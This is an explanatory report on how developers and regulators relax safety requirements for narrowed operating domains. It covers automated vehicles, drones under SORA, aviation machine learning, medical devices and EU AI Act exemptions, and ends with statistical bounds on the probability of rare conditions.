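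According to *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), the engineers first wanted the protective vehicle for road workers to drive unmanned in the right-hand lane too, so that it could get around obstacles. They later confined unmanned driving to hard shoulders and to acceleration and deceleration lanes, at 10 km/h with a tolerance of 2 km/h. They also limited how far the vehicle could turn its wheels in automated operation. After these changes, one safety goal fell from grade D to grade B, but grade D then applied to the steering limiter.

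*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) explains the difference between the two grades. If the vehicle swerves into moving traffic at full steering lock, other drivers can hardly avoid it, so controllability is C3 and the grade is D. If it drifts across more slowly, they usually can, so controllability is C1 and the grade is B. The engineers still had to build the limit on the steering angle to the strictest grade, but that limit was simple. With many useful restrictions, the developer likewise moves a heavy requirement from a complicated part to a simple one that enforces the restriction.

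ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, meaning departures from the specified behaviour, so it can miss hazards that the specification omits. This gap matters to anyone who edits a domain. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example of potholes. If the specification requires the vehicle to slow down on bad road surfaces, engineers will analyse what happens if it does not. If the specification leaves potholes out, failing to slow down is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no requirement about potholes, even though the road still has them.

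### From acceptable harm to a permitted failure rate

Quantitative methods start with a limit on harm and work back to a limit on failures. Werling and colleagues describe the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Their examples use illustrative numbers rather than BMW's actual figures.

For situations that come and go quickly, they multiply four quantities:

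injury rate = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ is how often the situation occurs per hour of driving, *p_b* is the chance that the system then behaves dangerously, *p_c* is the chance that this leads to a collision, and *p_i* is the chance that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. For a situation that lasts for some time, such as following a truck, the calculation instead uses the share of driving time spent in it and the hourly rate of dangerous behaviour during that time.

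In one example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. An automated car that carries straight on will hit it. Fleet data put this situation at once every 50 hours, or 0.02 per hour. A collision is certain if the system does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that always failed to react would therefore kill someone 0.002 times per hour, or once every 500 hours. If the developer allows this situation one death per billion hours, then:

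p_b = 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The requirement allows the system to fail to react once in two million encounters. If the situation were a hundred times rarer, the requirement could allow one failure in 20,000 encounters.

Under ISO 26262 the same example scores E2, C3 and S3, which add up to 8 and give grade B. That is two grades below the strictest, yet the system is allowed to fail only once in two million encounters. The grade mostly governs how carefully engineers build the hardware and software, while the failure probability also covers sensors and software that work as designed but sometimes miss an obstacle. Showing that exposure is low enough for grade B therefore justifies a lighter development process but not a detector that misses more cars.

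A hazard can also be so rare that it needs no requirement. Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls onto the motorway between the automated car and the car ahead. They assume that one tree falls on a German motorway every five years and estimate that a car driving in traffic jams meets this hazard 6 times per billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and one in ten of these collisions causes severe injury, the rate is 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. They accept this as a small part of the total and write no requirement for falling trees.

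If the risk is unacceptable and the developer can't achieve the required failure rate, the developer can change the product. In another example, the permitted rate of inappropriate lane changes is lower than the planned sensors can realistically achieve, so Werling and colleagues advise leaving out automatic lane changes. They consider such changes to the product the most powerful way to reduce risk.

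*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) uses a simpler calculation for regulatory tests. The regulator sets a tolerable rate λ for outcomes of each severity. The share of runs of a scenario that may end in an outcome of that severity is λ ÷ *e*, where *e* is the estimated rate at which the scenario occurs. If the tolerable rate is one fatal crash per 10 million hours, a system may have a fatal crash in 1 of 10 million runs of a scenario that occurs once an hour, and in 1 of 10,000 runs of a scenario that occurs once every 1,000 hours.

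Both methods require the developer to know the exposure, so an error in the exposure estimate causes an error in the requirement. If the developer assumes the blocked lane occurs every 50 hours but it actually occurs every 5, a system that just meets its permitted failure rate will kill ten times as many people as the budget allows.

### Splitting a situation into rare pieces

Any situation becomes rare if an analyst describes it in enough detail. The shuttle meets pedestrians constantly, but it seldom meets one carrying an umbrella on the library crossing on a Tuesday evening. An analyst could divide "pedestrian ahead" into hundreds of such situations, put each in a low exposure class, and grade the braking requirement B or A in every one, even though a single brake fault would endanger all those pedestrians.

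ISO 26262 gives some protection against lowering a grade by splitting situations into rarer ones. As Schildbach explains, a requirement that serves several safety goals inherits the highest grade among them. Splitting off one rare situation therefore doesn't lower the grade of the brakes if they also serve a common situation graded D. But if the analyst also splits the common situation into rarer ones graded below D, the brakes no longer inherit a D.

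Myers and Saigol's method has the same weakness in numerical form, because they apply the tolerable rate to each scenario separately, which they note is a common way to treat hazards in risk assessment. For example, a scenario might occur once an hour, with a tolerable rate of one fatal crash per 10 million hours. If the analyst divides it into ten equally common versions, each occurs once in ten hours and may end in a fatal crash once in a million occurrences. Together the ten versions permit one fatal crash per million hours, ten times the original limit. In general, dividing a scenario into *k* parts multiplies the permitted harm by *k*.

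The remedy is to set the total first. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries or deaths. The developer divides possible incidents into types and estimates how much each type contributes to each class. In one of their invented examples, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The contributions of all the types must add up to less than the maximum for the class, however finely the incidents are divided.

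Warg and colleagues classify incidents because they consider a complete list of situations unachievable for most automated vehicles. A shuttle might hit someone in a virtually endless number of situations, but an analyst can define a few types of collision so that every conceivable collision belongs to exactly one type.

ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, has an annex with an example that derives a tolerable rate for one dangerous behaviour from an acceptable rate of harm. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the example gives that one behaviour the whole allowance, although several behaviours can lead to the same harm. The paper instead sums over every known combination of triggering condition, dangerous behaviour and hazardous event. Because combinations can overlap,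 the sum may count some harm twice, so it is an upper limit on the harm from known combinations. It cannot include combinations that nobody has identified.

Dividing a domain into parts need not loosen the overall safety limit. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets separate limits for different road types and speeds. It calculates the acceptable chance of hitting a pedestrian per encounter by dividing the average time between encounters by the acceptable average time between accidents. If a vehicle meets a pedestrian every 10 hours and may have one accident in 100 million hours, it may hit 1 in 10 million of the pedestrians it meets. On a road where pedestrians appear every 1,000 hours, it may hit 1 in 100,000. Because a vehicle is on only one type of road at a time, meeting the hourly accident limit on each type also meets it overall,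 however many types there are. The total accident rate can exceed the limit if an analyst gives the full allowance to each of several hazards that can arise in the same hour.

A finer description is sometimes more accurate. Werling and colleagues note that the controllability score in ISO 26262 is limited to what drivers and other road users do to avoid a collision. If some other circumstance often prevents the collision, the score is too pessimistic, and they let the analyst include that circumstance in the definition of the situation, which may lower the exposure class. In the first risk assessment, however, they define situations only by what affects the consequences, not by what might cause the system to fail. Rain can make a late reaction more likely, but they would not create a separate, rarer situation called "blocked lane in the rain" at this stage. This rule keeps the list of situations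 short and prevents the analyst from splitting a hazard according to its causes.

### When a narrower domain is harder

If the developer excludes conditions that make up a share *q* of operation, the share of each remaining condition rises, because it is divided by 1 − *q*. Excluding fog raises rain's share of the shuttle's trips from 9.5% to 9.55%, which hardly matters, but excluding a common condition has a much larger effect.

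Suppose students prefer to walk in good weather, so the university runs the shuttle only in rain and fog. The new domain lies inside the old one and covers a tenth of the trips. Rain now accounts for 95% of trips and fog for 5%, and the failure rate is 5.95 ÷ 0.1 = 59.5 per million trips, nearly nine times what it was. The shuttle would therefore need stricter safety requirements, even though its domain had shrunk by 90%.

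Putze and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which sheets of ice fall from the roof of a truck onto the automated car behind it. Restricting the system to traffic jams, or to times when it is following another vehicle, seems cautious but increases exposure to this hazard, because a truck is more likely to be in front. Traffic jams are slow, so restricting the system to them may still reduce risk overall, but the developer has to recalculate the exposure for every condition that remains.

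The acceptable level of risk may change too. BMW requires a positive risk balance, meaning the system must cause fewer injuries on average than human drivers would. Werling and colleagues warn that excluding dangerous conditions can make this criterion stricter, because human drivers also have fewer accidents in the narrower domain.

This could remove much of the shuttle's advantage. Suppose the regulator based its limit of 3 dangerous failures per million trips on the record of human minibus drivers, who had 2 per million in clear weather and rain and about 200 per million in fog. The shuttle never drives in fog, so the fair limit is 2 per million. It still passes at 1.86 per million, but its failure rate in rain can now rise only to about 1.15 in 100,000 before it exceeds the limit, instead of 2.2 in 100,000.

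### Exposure that depends on the system

Warg and colleagues argue that exposure is partly a design choice for an automated vehicle, because the vehicle chooses its own route and speed. An ordinary car component chooses neither, so its developer can reasonably approximate exposure as a fact about the surroundings, taking it from a log and entering it into the calculation.

They consider a car with a brake fault that limits its deceleration to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. If a human is driving, the analyst asks how often drivers need to brake harder than that. An automated vehicle that has detected the fault can slow down earlier and leave larger gaps. Even a comfort rule may be enough, because a vehicle that plans its driving to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² will very rarely need more than 4 m/s².

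Careful driving can support a lighter requirement, since a vehicle that avoids emergencies needs less emergency braking. But the argument can become circular. The developer justifies a weaker brake requirement with low exposure, and justifies the low exposure with careful driving, which the safety case has yet to establish. Putze and colleagues conclude that developers need to validate exposure separately for each system, or at least give a reason for treating it as independent of the system.

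The problem is easy to miss when the figures come from human drivers. Suppose the campus minibus drivers always slowed to walking pace outside the lecture hall because they knew students stepped out there. Their log would contain few sudden encounters. A shuttle that passes the same door at 25 km/h would have more, even though the route, the students and the weather are the same.

Warg and colleagues would leave exposure out of the top-level requirement. Their safety goals limit how often each type of incident may occur, and the vehicle can use current information, such as where pedestrians usually cross or whether there is snow, to meet them. This fits local conditions better than one exposure figure for every season and street. The developer still has to estimate exposure to show that the vehicle stays within the incident limits, and the information the vehicle relies on must be trustworthy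 enough for safety decisions.

### Averages, people and fleets

The average risk can be low even when a few people face a high risk, as in Wiesbrock's example of the railway detector. Suppose that one shuttle trip in 500 carries a wheelchair user, and that the shuttle is 100 times as likely to fail dangerously on those trips. If the rate is 1.86 per million on all other trips, it is 186 per million for a wheelchair user, but the overall average is about 2.2, which is within the limit of 3.

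Warg and colleagues raise this problem about their own method, under which a developer could meet a strict limit on total deaths even though everyone killed was a child, because children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults. They think people would hardly accept this even if the total were well below what human drivers cause. One answer is Wiesbrock's separate limits for each group. Another is in ISO 21448, which, as Putze and colleagues report, requires both that the remaining risk meet the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.

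With a separate limit of this kind, restricting the domain is more attractive than arguing that exposure is low. If the developer improves the shuttle in fog to 2.3 failures in 10,000 trips, the average meets the target exactly, but each foggy trip is still 77 times as dangerous as the target allows. The cleaners who ride at dawn, when the fog is thickest, would bear most of that risk. Parking the shuttle in fog spares them that risk, though they may then have to walk or drive instead. The risk sum excludes the danger of those journeys because it covers only the shuttle's trips.

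Large fleets raise a different objection, because an event that is rare for one car can happen every day across a manufacturer's fleet. Suppose 100,000 cars have a system like BMW's and each uses it for 100 hours a year. In the example from Werling and colleagues, each car meets the partly blocked lane twice a year, so the fleet meets it 200,000 times. If the cars fail to react once in two million encounters, there will be one collision every ten years. If the developer had treated the situation as rare enough to ignore, there would be 200,000 collisions and 20,000 deaths every year.

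Even the same fleet would encounter a falling tree only about once every 17 years, with one severe injury in roughly 170 years. Fleet size doesn't change the risk per hour, so it gives no reason to tighten a limit that was already correct. But an exposure class such as E2 describes a single vehicle's experience, so it is not enough to justify dropping a requirement. Underestimating how often a condition occurs also has worse consequences in a larger fleet, because every car has the same lightened requirement.

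## Standards and laws that ease duties for restricted uses

Drone regulators already allow lighter requirements for flights in less dangerous places, and they determine those requirements through a procedure with lookup tables. Other regulators relax their requirements less. Some let developers cover a narrower range of conditions but keep the same standard within it, and others consider only what a product is for.

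### From a location to a set of requirements

The drone procedure, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones. It covers a middle category of flights, between low-risk ones that need no authorisation and those that need certification similar to that of conventional aircraft. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5, which EASA added to the EU's drone rules on 29 September 2025. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), announced that it would accept only this version for new applications from 31 March 2026.

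SORA starts from fixed safety targets. Drones should kill fewer than one person on the ground per million flight hours. They should cause fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly look out for each other, and no more than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. The targets cover only people who have no part in the operation, and they are the same over a desert and a city. The permitted rate of losing control depends on where the drone flies. A drone can crash more often over an empty field than over a town without killing more people, so its operator has less to prove.

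The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the area where it might come down. The airspace then receives an air risk class from *a*, where crewed aircraft are almost never present, to *d*, where the drone would often meet them. A table combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL determines how demanding each of 17 safety objectives is. The objectives cover areas such as crew training, maintenance, the radio link and the drone's design.

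Each objective has a low, medium or high level of robustness, which is the lower of two ratings, one for how much a measure reduces risk and one for assurance, or how certain the authority can be that it does. At low assurance, the operator declares that the measure works. At medium, the operator supplies evidence, typically from tests or past flights. At high, a competent third party verifies it. A highly effective measure therefore has low robustness if only the operator's declaration supports it. A lower SAIL weakens the requirement and also reduces the evidence needed to show that it is met.

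### One drone over a test range and over a town

Suppose a company has a drone that is 2.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies the drone beyond the pilot's sight over a fenced test range, in airspace reserved for the purpose. It then wants to make the same flights over a suburb, in class *c* airspace. Before the company takes any measures to reduce the risk, the tables give these results:

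| | Test range | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per km² | Only those involved | Under 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 1 | 6 |
| Air risk class | a | c |
| SAIL | I | V |
| System for avoiding other aircraft | Not required | Medium robustness |
| The 17 safety objectives | 8 low, 9 need no proof | 14 high, 3 medium |
| Proof of the design | Designer's statement | Type certificate |

The last row comes from EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the EU's version of SORA. A type certificate is EASA's formal approval of an aircraft design. At SAIL IV, EASA asks instead for a design verification report, which is less extensive, and at SAIL III or below the national authority may accept the designer's own statement.

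The company can reduce the requirements for flying over the suburb. If the drone cannot break through the roof of a house and most people below are indoors, the ground risk class falls to 5 and the SAIL to IV. A parachute that softens the impact could reduce the ground risk class to 4, but the SAIL would stay at IV because no flight in air risk class *c* can score lower. If the company also kept the drone within the pilot's sight, the air risk class would fall to *b* and the SAIL to III.

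A restriction lowers the overall level only if it reduces the risk that determines that level, so the fence around the test range might not lower it. In airspace with air risk class *d*, every flight that SORA covers is SAIL VI, even if there is nobody on the ground.

Some restrictions that sound sensible earn no credit under SORA. If the company promised to fly at 10 metres per second, the first ground risk table would still use the drone's top speed of 30. EASA explains that an operator may be unable to guarantee the lower speed once the drone is out of control. By contrast, a fence still keeps people away after a loss of control.

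### Protecting the neighbouring area

At SAIL I, the company has proved little about the drone's reliability, which is acceptable only while the drone stays over the test range. SORA therefore has a separate containment requirement. The company defines the space where it plans to fly, then a margin around it from which the crew must bring the drone back. Beyond this margin is a buffer on the ground, where a drone that has escaped should end its flight, for example because an emergency system has cut its motors. If the drone flies beyond the buffer, the event is a flyaway.

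The neighbouring area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For this drone, the distance is 5.4 km (30 m/s × 180 s). The company calculates the average population density there, because JARUS assumes that a flyaway goes in a random direction. It must also check for large outdoor gatherings within 1 km.

For a drone of this size that could not break into a house, the tables require these levels of containment:

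| Surroundings | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 people per km², no gathering above 40,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 5,000 to 50,000 people per km², no gathering above 40,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Gathering of 40,000 to 400,000 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Gathering above 400,000 | Not permitted | Not permitted | Medium | Low |

The containment requirement becomes stricter from right to left. An operator who has met the SAIL V requirements has already shown that the drone rarely goes out of control, so the drone needs only low containment. The operator of the test-range drone has shown much less and may need high containment. The same trade-off applied to the campus shuttle in fog.

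Suppose an open-air stadium with 60,000 seats is 800 metres from the test range. On match days the company needs high containment, and EASA expects the national authority to require a design verification report for the containment system. The rest of the drone still needs only the designer's statement. As with the steering limiter on the protective vehicle for road workers, the strict requirement applies to the part that enforces the restriction. The company could avoid this requirement by not flying on match days, but it would need a procedure for finding out when matches take place.

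In the UK's version of SORA, the Civil Aviation Authority's *COR* divides containment into four criteria. The drone must stay within its operational volume, and its flight must end if it leaves. The operator must define a suitable buffer, and the drone must stay inside that buffer, though this last criterion does not apply at low robustness.

DCRO's *Probability of a UAS flyaway* (2025) reports that, for low containment, JARUS assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the drone leaves its operational volume and a 1 in 10 chance that the emergency system then fails to end the flight. Multiplying these gives a flyaway chance of 1 in 10,000. This result holds only if the 1 in 10 figure accounts for faults that cause both failures, such as a software error that steers the drone out of its area and also blocks the command to stop.

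An operator could try to manipulate the calculation by drawing a larger operational volume than it needs, so that the neighbouring area contains fewer people on average. JARUS tells authorities to watch for areas that applicants include only for this purpose. Like splitting a common hazard into rare pieces, this improves the figure without reducing the danger.

### What counts as evidence for a drone operator

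To get the lowest ground risk class, the company must ensure that no uninvolved people are on the test range, and the authority can ask how it does so. A statement in the operating manual that the range is private would be weak evidence if walkers regularly crossed it.

For a drone flight over a town, the operator's evidence is statistical and uses population densities from a map that the authority has approved. The operator takes the highest density in the area at risk, even if most of the route is over fields. The map squares range from about 200 metres across for low flights to several kilometres for very high ones. If the available map is more detailed, the authority should smooth it, which makes it harder for operators to claim a lower risk because of small gaps between houses.

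The maps can be badly wrong because, according to EASA, those based on census data typically treat commercial, leisure and industrial areas as unpopulated, although they can be crowded during the day. A shopping centre may therefore look as safe to fly over as a forest. An operator can offer better data, such as satellite images or local observations. It can also claim a lower ground risk class by flying when fewer people are about, with the class falling by one for roughly each tenfold reduction in the number of people at risk.

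Under these rules, usage statistics can justify a lighter requirement, but the statistics are grouped into broad bands. For this drone, the ground risk class is the same at 600 people per km² as at 4,000. An error in the density estimate therefore often makes no difference, although a small error near the edge of a band can change the class. In the earlier formula for a permitted failure rate, every error carries through to the result in full.

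### Machine learning in aircraft

EASA also oversees aircraft that carry people, for which the size of the domain has less influence on how strict the requirements are. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sorts AI systems by their relation to the crew. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems work with them as a team. The guidance scales its objectives to this level and to an assurance level, which reflects how serious a failure of the learned component would be.

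Narrowing an ODD lowers the required assurance level only if it also makes the worst outcome less serious. A neural network that finds the runway could contribute to a crash in clear weather as well as in fog. If the developer restricts it to clear weather, the network still needs the same assurance level and the same reliability inside its domain, but the developer needs less evidence because training and testing cover fewer conditions.

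The developer has to specify the parameters of the operational design domain, so a statement that the network is "for clear weather" would be too vague. How often conditions occur matters mainly because the data must represent the declared domain.

EASA is using this guidance as the basis for formal rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

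### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules apply to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. They require each manufacturer to make a safety case and run a safety management system.

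The manufacturer must describe the ODD. In the draft that the law firm Sidley summarised, this description includes the following:

- geographic limits
- road types, road conditions and speed limits
- weather and lighting
- other road users and traffic

An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver inside its operational design domain, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT.

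The required level of safety therefore does not fall when a manufacturer chooses a smaller domain. It can rise if people drive more safely in that domain, as under BMW's positive risk balance, which compares the system with human drivers. The manufacturer still benefits because its safety case can cover fewer situations.

Sidley's list includes conditions but not how often each occurs. A manufacturer could not qualify for a lower standard of driving in fog by showing that the campus is seldom foggy. Experience from real traffic matters after approval, when the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant occurrences and use them to refine its list of hazards.

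The rules also lack a shared vocabulary for ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a list of future work from the UN group on automated driving, includes a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the subjects that the original texts did not address. Until the group agrees on a taxonomy, an authority may struggle to tell whether one declared domain is narrower than another.

### Medical devices and their intended purpose

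Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), the risk class of a device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other medical software is in class I.

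Software in a lower class faces lighter checks before sale. The manufacturer of ordinary class I software declares that it meets the requirements, whereas an independent organisation known as a notified body must assess software in the higher classes. The class depends on the harm the software could cause, regardless of how often people use it. Limiting software to adults over 50 doesn't lower its class if a missed diagnosis could still kill them, but the manufacturer then needs clinical evidence only for that group.

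That evidence may not carry over to another hospital, even when the stated purpose covers that hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a US model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the health records company that developed it, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5.

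On about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the team chose, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than the change of hospital. But a purpose such as "warn of sepsis in hospital patients" covers both Michigan and the hospitals where Epic developed the model, so it gives a regulator no reason to expect a drop in performance. A regulator who relies on the intended purpose also needs evidence from the population that will use the device.

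### Narrow tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and normally treats systems for these uses as high-risk. Their providers then have duties that include risk management, control of data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also be intended for at least one of these purposes:

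- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment
- to prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that sorts job applications by post may qualify, but if it scores applicants on how well they would do the job, it is profiling them and stays high-risk, even for a narrowly defined vacancy.

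The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning before selling the system. It must also enter the system in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026). These duties are much lighter than the full high-risk requirements, but a national authority can challenge the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those requirements.

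In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly, and that a component loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, a provider must describe the intended purpose consistently in all its materials and cannot escape the high-risk class merely by adding a disclaimer.

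Putting a person in charge of the final decision is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human involvement can help show that a task is only preparatory, but it does not change what the system is for.

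The four conditions do not depend on how much a tool is used, so one that ranks ten applicants a year has the same status as one that ranks ten million. This protects the ten applicants, each of whom could miss out on a job because of a bad ranking. But the law has no equivalent of a population map for checking whether an exempt tool is as harmless as its provider claims.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law that sets these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Management Solutions' earlier *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* described the dates as proposals.

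A company may later use an exempt tool for a riskier purpose, for example by treating its document categories as a ranking of candidates. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company is therefore legally responsible for leaving the exempt use, whereas a drone operator has to install a device that ends the flight.

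## Bounding the probability of rare conditions

A developer who relaxes a requirement because a condition is rare needs an upper limit on how often the condition occurs. When the condition is a measured quantity going too high, such as wind speed or the speed of an approaching cyclist, statisticians call this limit a tail-probability bound. Different bounds rest on different assumptions and can differ by a factor of more than 100,000 for the same data.

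Suppose cyclists on the shuttle's campus average 15 km/h, with a standard deviation of 4 km/h. The standard deviation measures how widely the speeds spread around the average. Its square, here 16, is the variance. The developer wants to design the shuttle for cyclists going up to 35 km/h and to treat faster ones as too rare to matter.

If the speeds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 3 cyclists in 10 million exceed 35 km/h, because that speed is five standard deviations above the mean. But the mean and standard deviation don't show that the speeds are normal. The group could also have a mean of 15 km/h and a standard deviation of 4 if 1% of the cyclists rode fast electric bikes at 40 km/h and the rest averaged 14.7 km/h with a standard deviation of 3.1. Then 1 cyclist in 100 would exceed the limit, about 35,000 times as many as under a normal distribution.

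### Bounds from the mean and variance

Markov's inequality uses only the mean, and applies to any quantity that cannot be negative:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ mean ÷ a

For the cyclists, this gives 15 ÷ 35, or 43%. If more than 43% of them rode at 35 km/h or faster, the average would exceed 15 km/h even if everyone else stood still.

Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance. For a quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

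P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 ÷ k²

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves Chebyshev's inequality by applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance from the mean. The average of this squared distance is the variance, so large distances must be rare if the variance is small. For example, the probability that a value lies at least *k* = 5 standard deviations from the mean is at most 4%.

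Chebyshev's inequality covers deviations in both directions, but the developer only cares about cyclists who are too fast. Cantelli's inequality covers one direction and is slightly tighter:

P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + k²)

This gives 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Without further assumptions, no formula can give a tighter bound. If 25 of every 26 cyclists on a campus rode at 14.2 km/h and the other rode at 35 km/h, the mean would be exactly 15, the standard deviation would be exactly 4, and 3.8% would reach 35 km/h.

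When only one direction matters, halving Chebyshev's limit is valid for a symmetric distribution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) halves the limit when it sets safety margins around a vehicle's expected path. For the cyclists, halving would give 2%, which is too low for the campus with two speeds.

Cantelli's inequality requires a large safety margin when the developer wants a small probability. To guarantee that at most 1% of cyclists exceed the design speed, the developer would have to set it at 55 km/h. For 0.1%, the design speed would be 141 km/h, which no campus cyclist will reach.

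Path planning for automated vehicles presents the same difficulty. *Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures* (2020) uses Cantelli's inequality to put an upper bound on the probability of a collision when the predicted positions of other road users don't follow a normal distribution. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) describes this inequality as "excessively conservative" for many applications and recommends tighter inequalities where their assumptions hold.

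One of these is the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which assumes that the distribution has a single peak. For *k* above about 1.63, it multiplies Chebyshev's limit by 4/9, which gives 1.8% for the cyclists. The developer would have to justify assuming a single peak, and the distribution for a campus with ordinary and electric bikes may well have two. Even if the assumption holds, the limit is still about 60,000 times the figure from the normal distribution. The normal figure is so much lower mainly because it assumes the exact shape of the bell curve far from the mean, where the developer has the least data.

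### When the mean and variance are estimates

These formulas require the true mean and variance, but a developer has only estimates from a sample. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) warn in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* that the common practice of substituting estimates for the true values can give unreliable results.

If the developer measures 20 cyclists on the campus with two speeds, there is a 46% chance that all of them ride at 14.2 km/h. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that nobody ever rides faster.

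Stellato and his co-authors describe a correction that Saw and colleagues derived in 1984. Suppose the developer measures *N* cyclists and calculates their mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. For the next cyclist's speed *X*:

P(|X − m| ≥ λs) ≤ ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²) ÷ (N²λ²)⌋ ÷ (N + 1)

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. At five sample standard deviations (λ = 5), the limit is 9.1% after 10 cyclists, 5.0% after 100 and 4.1% after 1,000. It approaches Chebyshev's 4% as the sample grows.

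This limit never falls below 1 in *N* + 1, however far away the design speed is, because the next cyclist could always be the most extreme of the group. The DLR method for drawing a domain boundary has the same minimum. The probability also covers the whole procedure of measuring *N* cyclists and then meeting another, so a developer who draws an unrepresentative sample may face a higher risk than the formula gives.

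Stellato and colleagues extend the result to several quantities at once. With many records, the limit approaches the number of quantities divided by λ². If the developer considers each cyclist's speed and sideways distance from the shuttle together, up to 8% of cyclists could lie outside an ellipse drawn at five standard deviations. With ten quantities, the limit would be 40%, so these bounds are of little use for a domain with many attributes.

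A developer could instead try to put a safe upper limit on the variance. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) does this, but needs an assumption about kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. A developer estimating how common extreme speeds are would therefore have to assume part of the answer.

### Limits from counting events

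If the developer has the individual records, it is usually better to count how often the condition occurred. Suppose the shuttle has made 400 trips and none was foggy. If fog affects a share *p* of trips and the trips are independent, the chance of a log with no fog is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For *n* trips without an event:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

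This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper bound of 0.75% for 400 trips, so the log is compatible with more fog than the 0.5% in the developer's operational profile.

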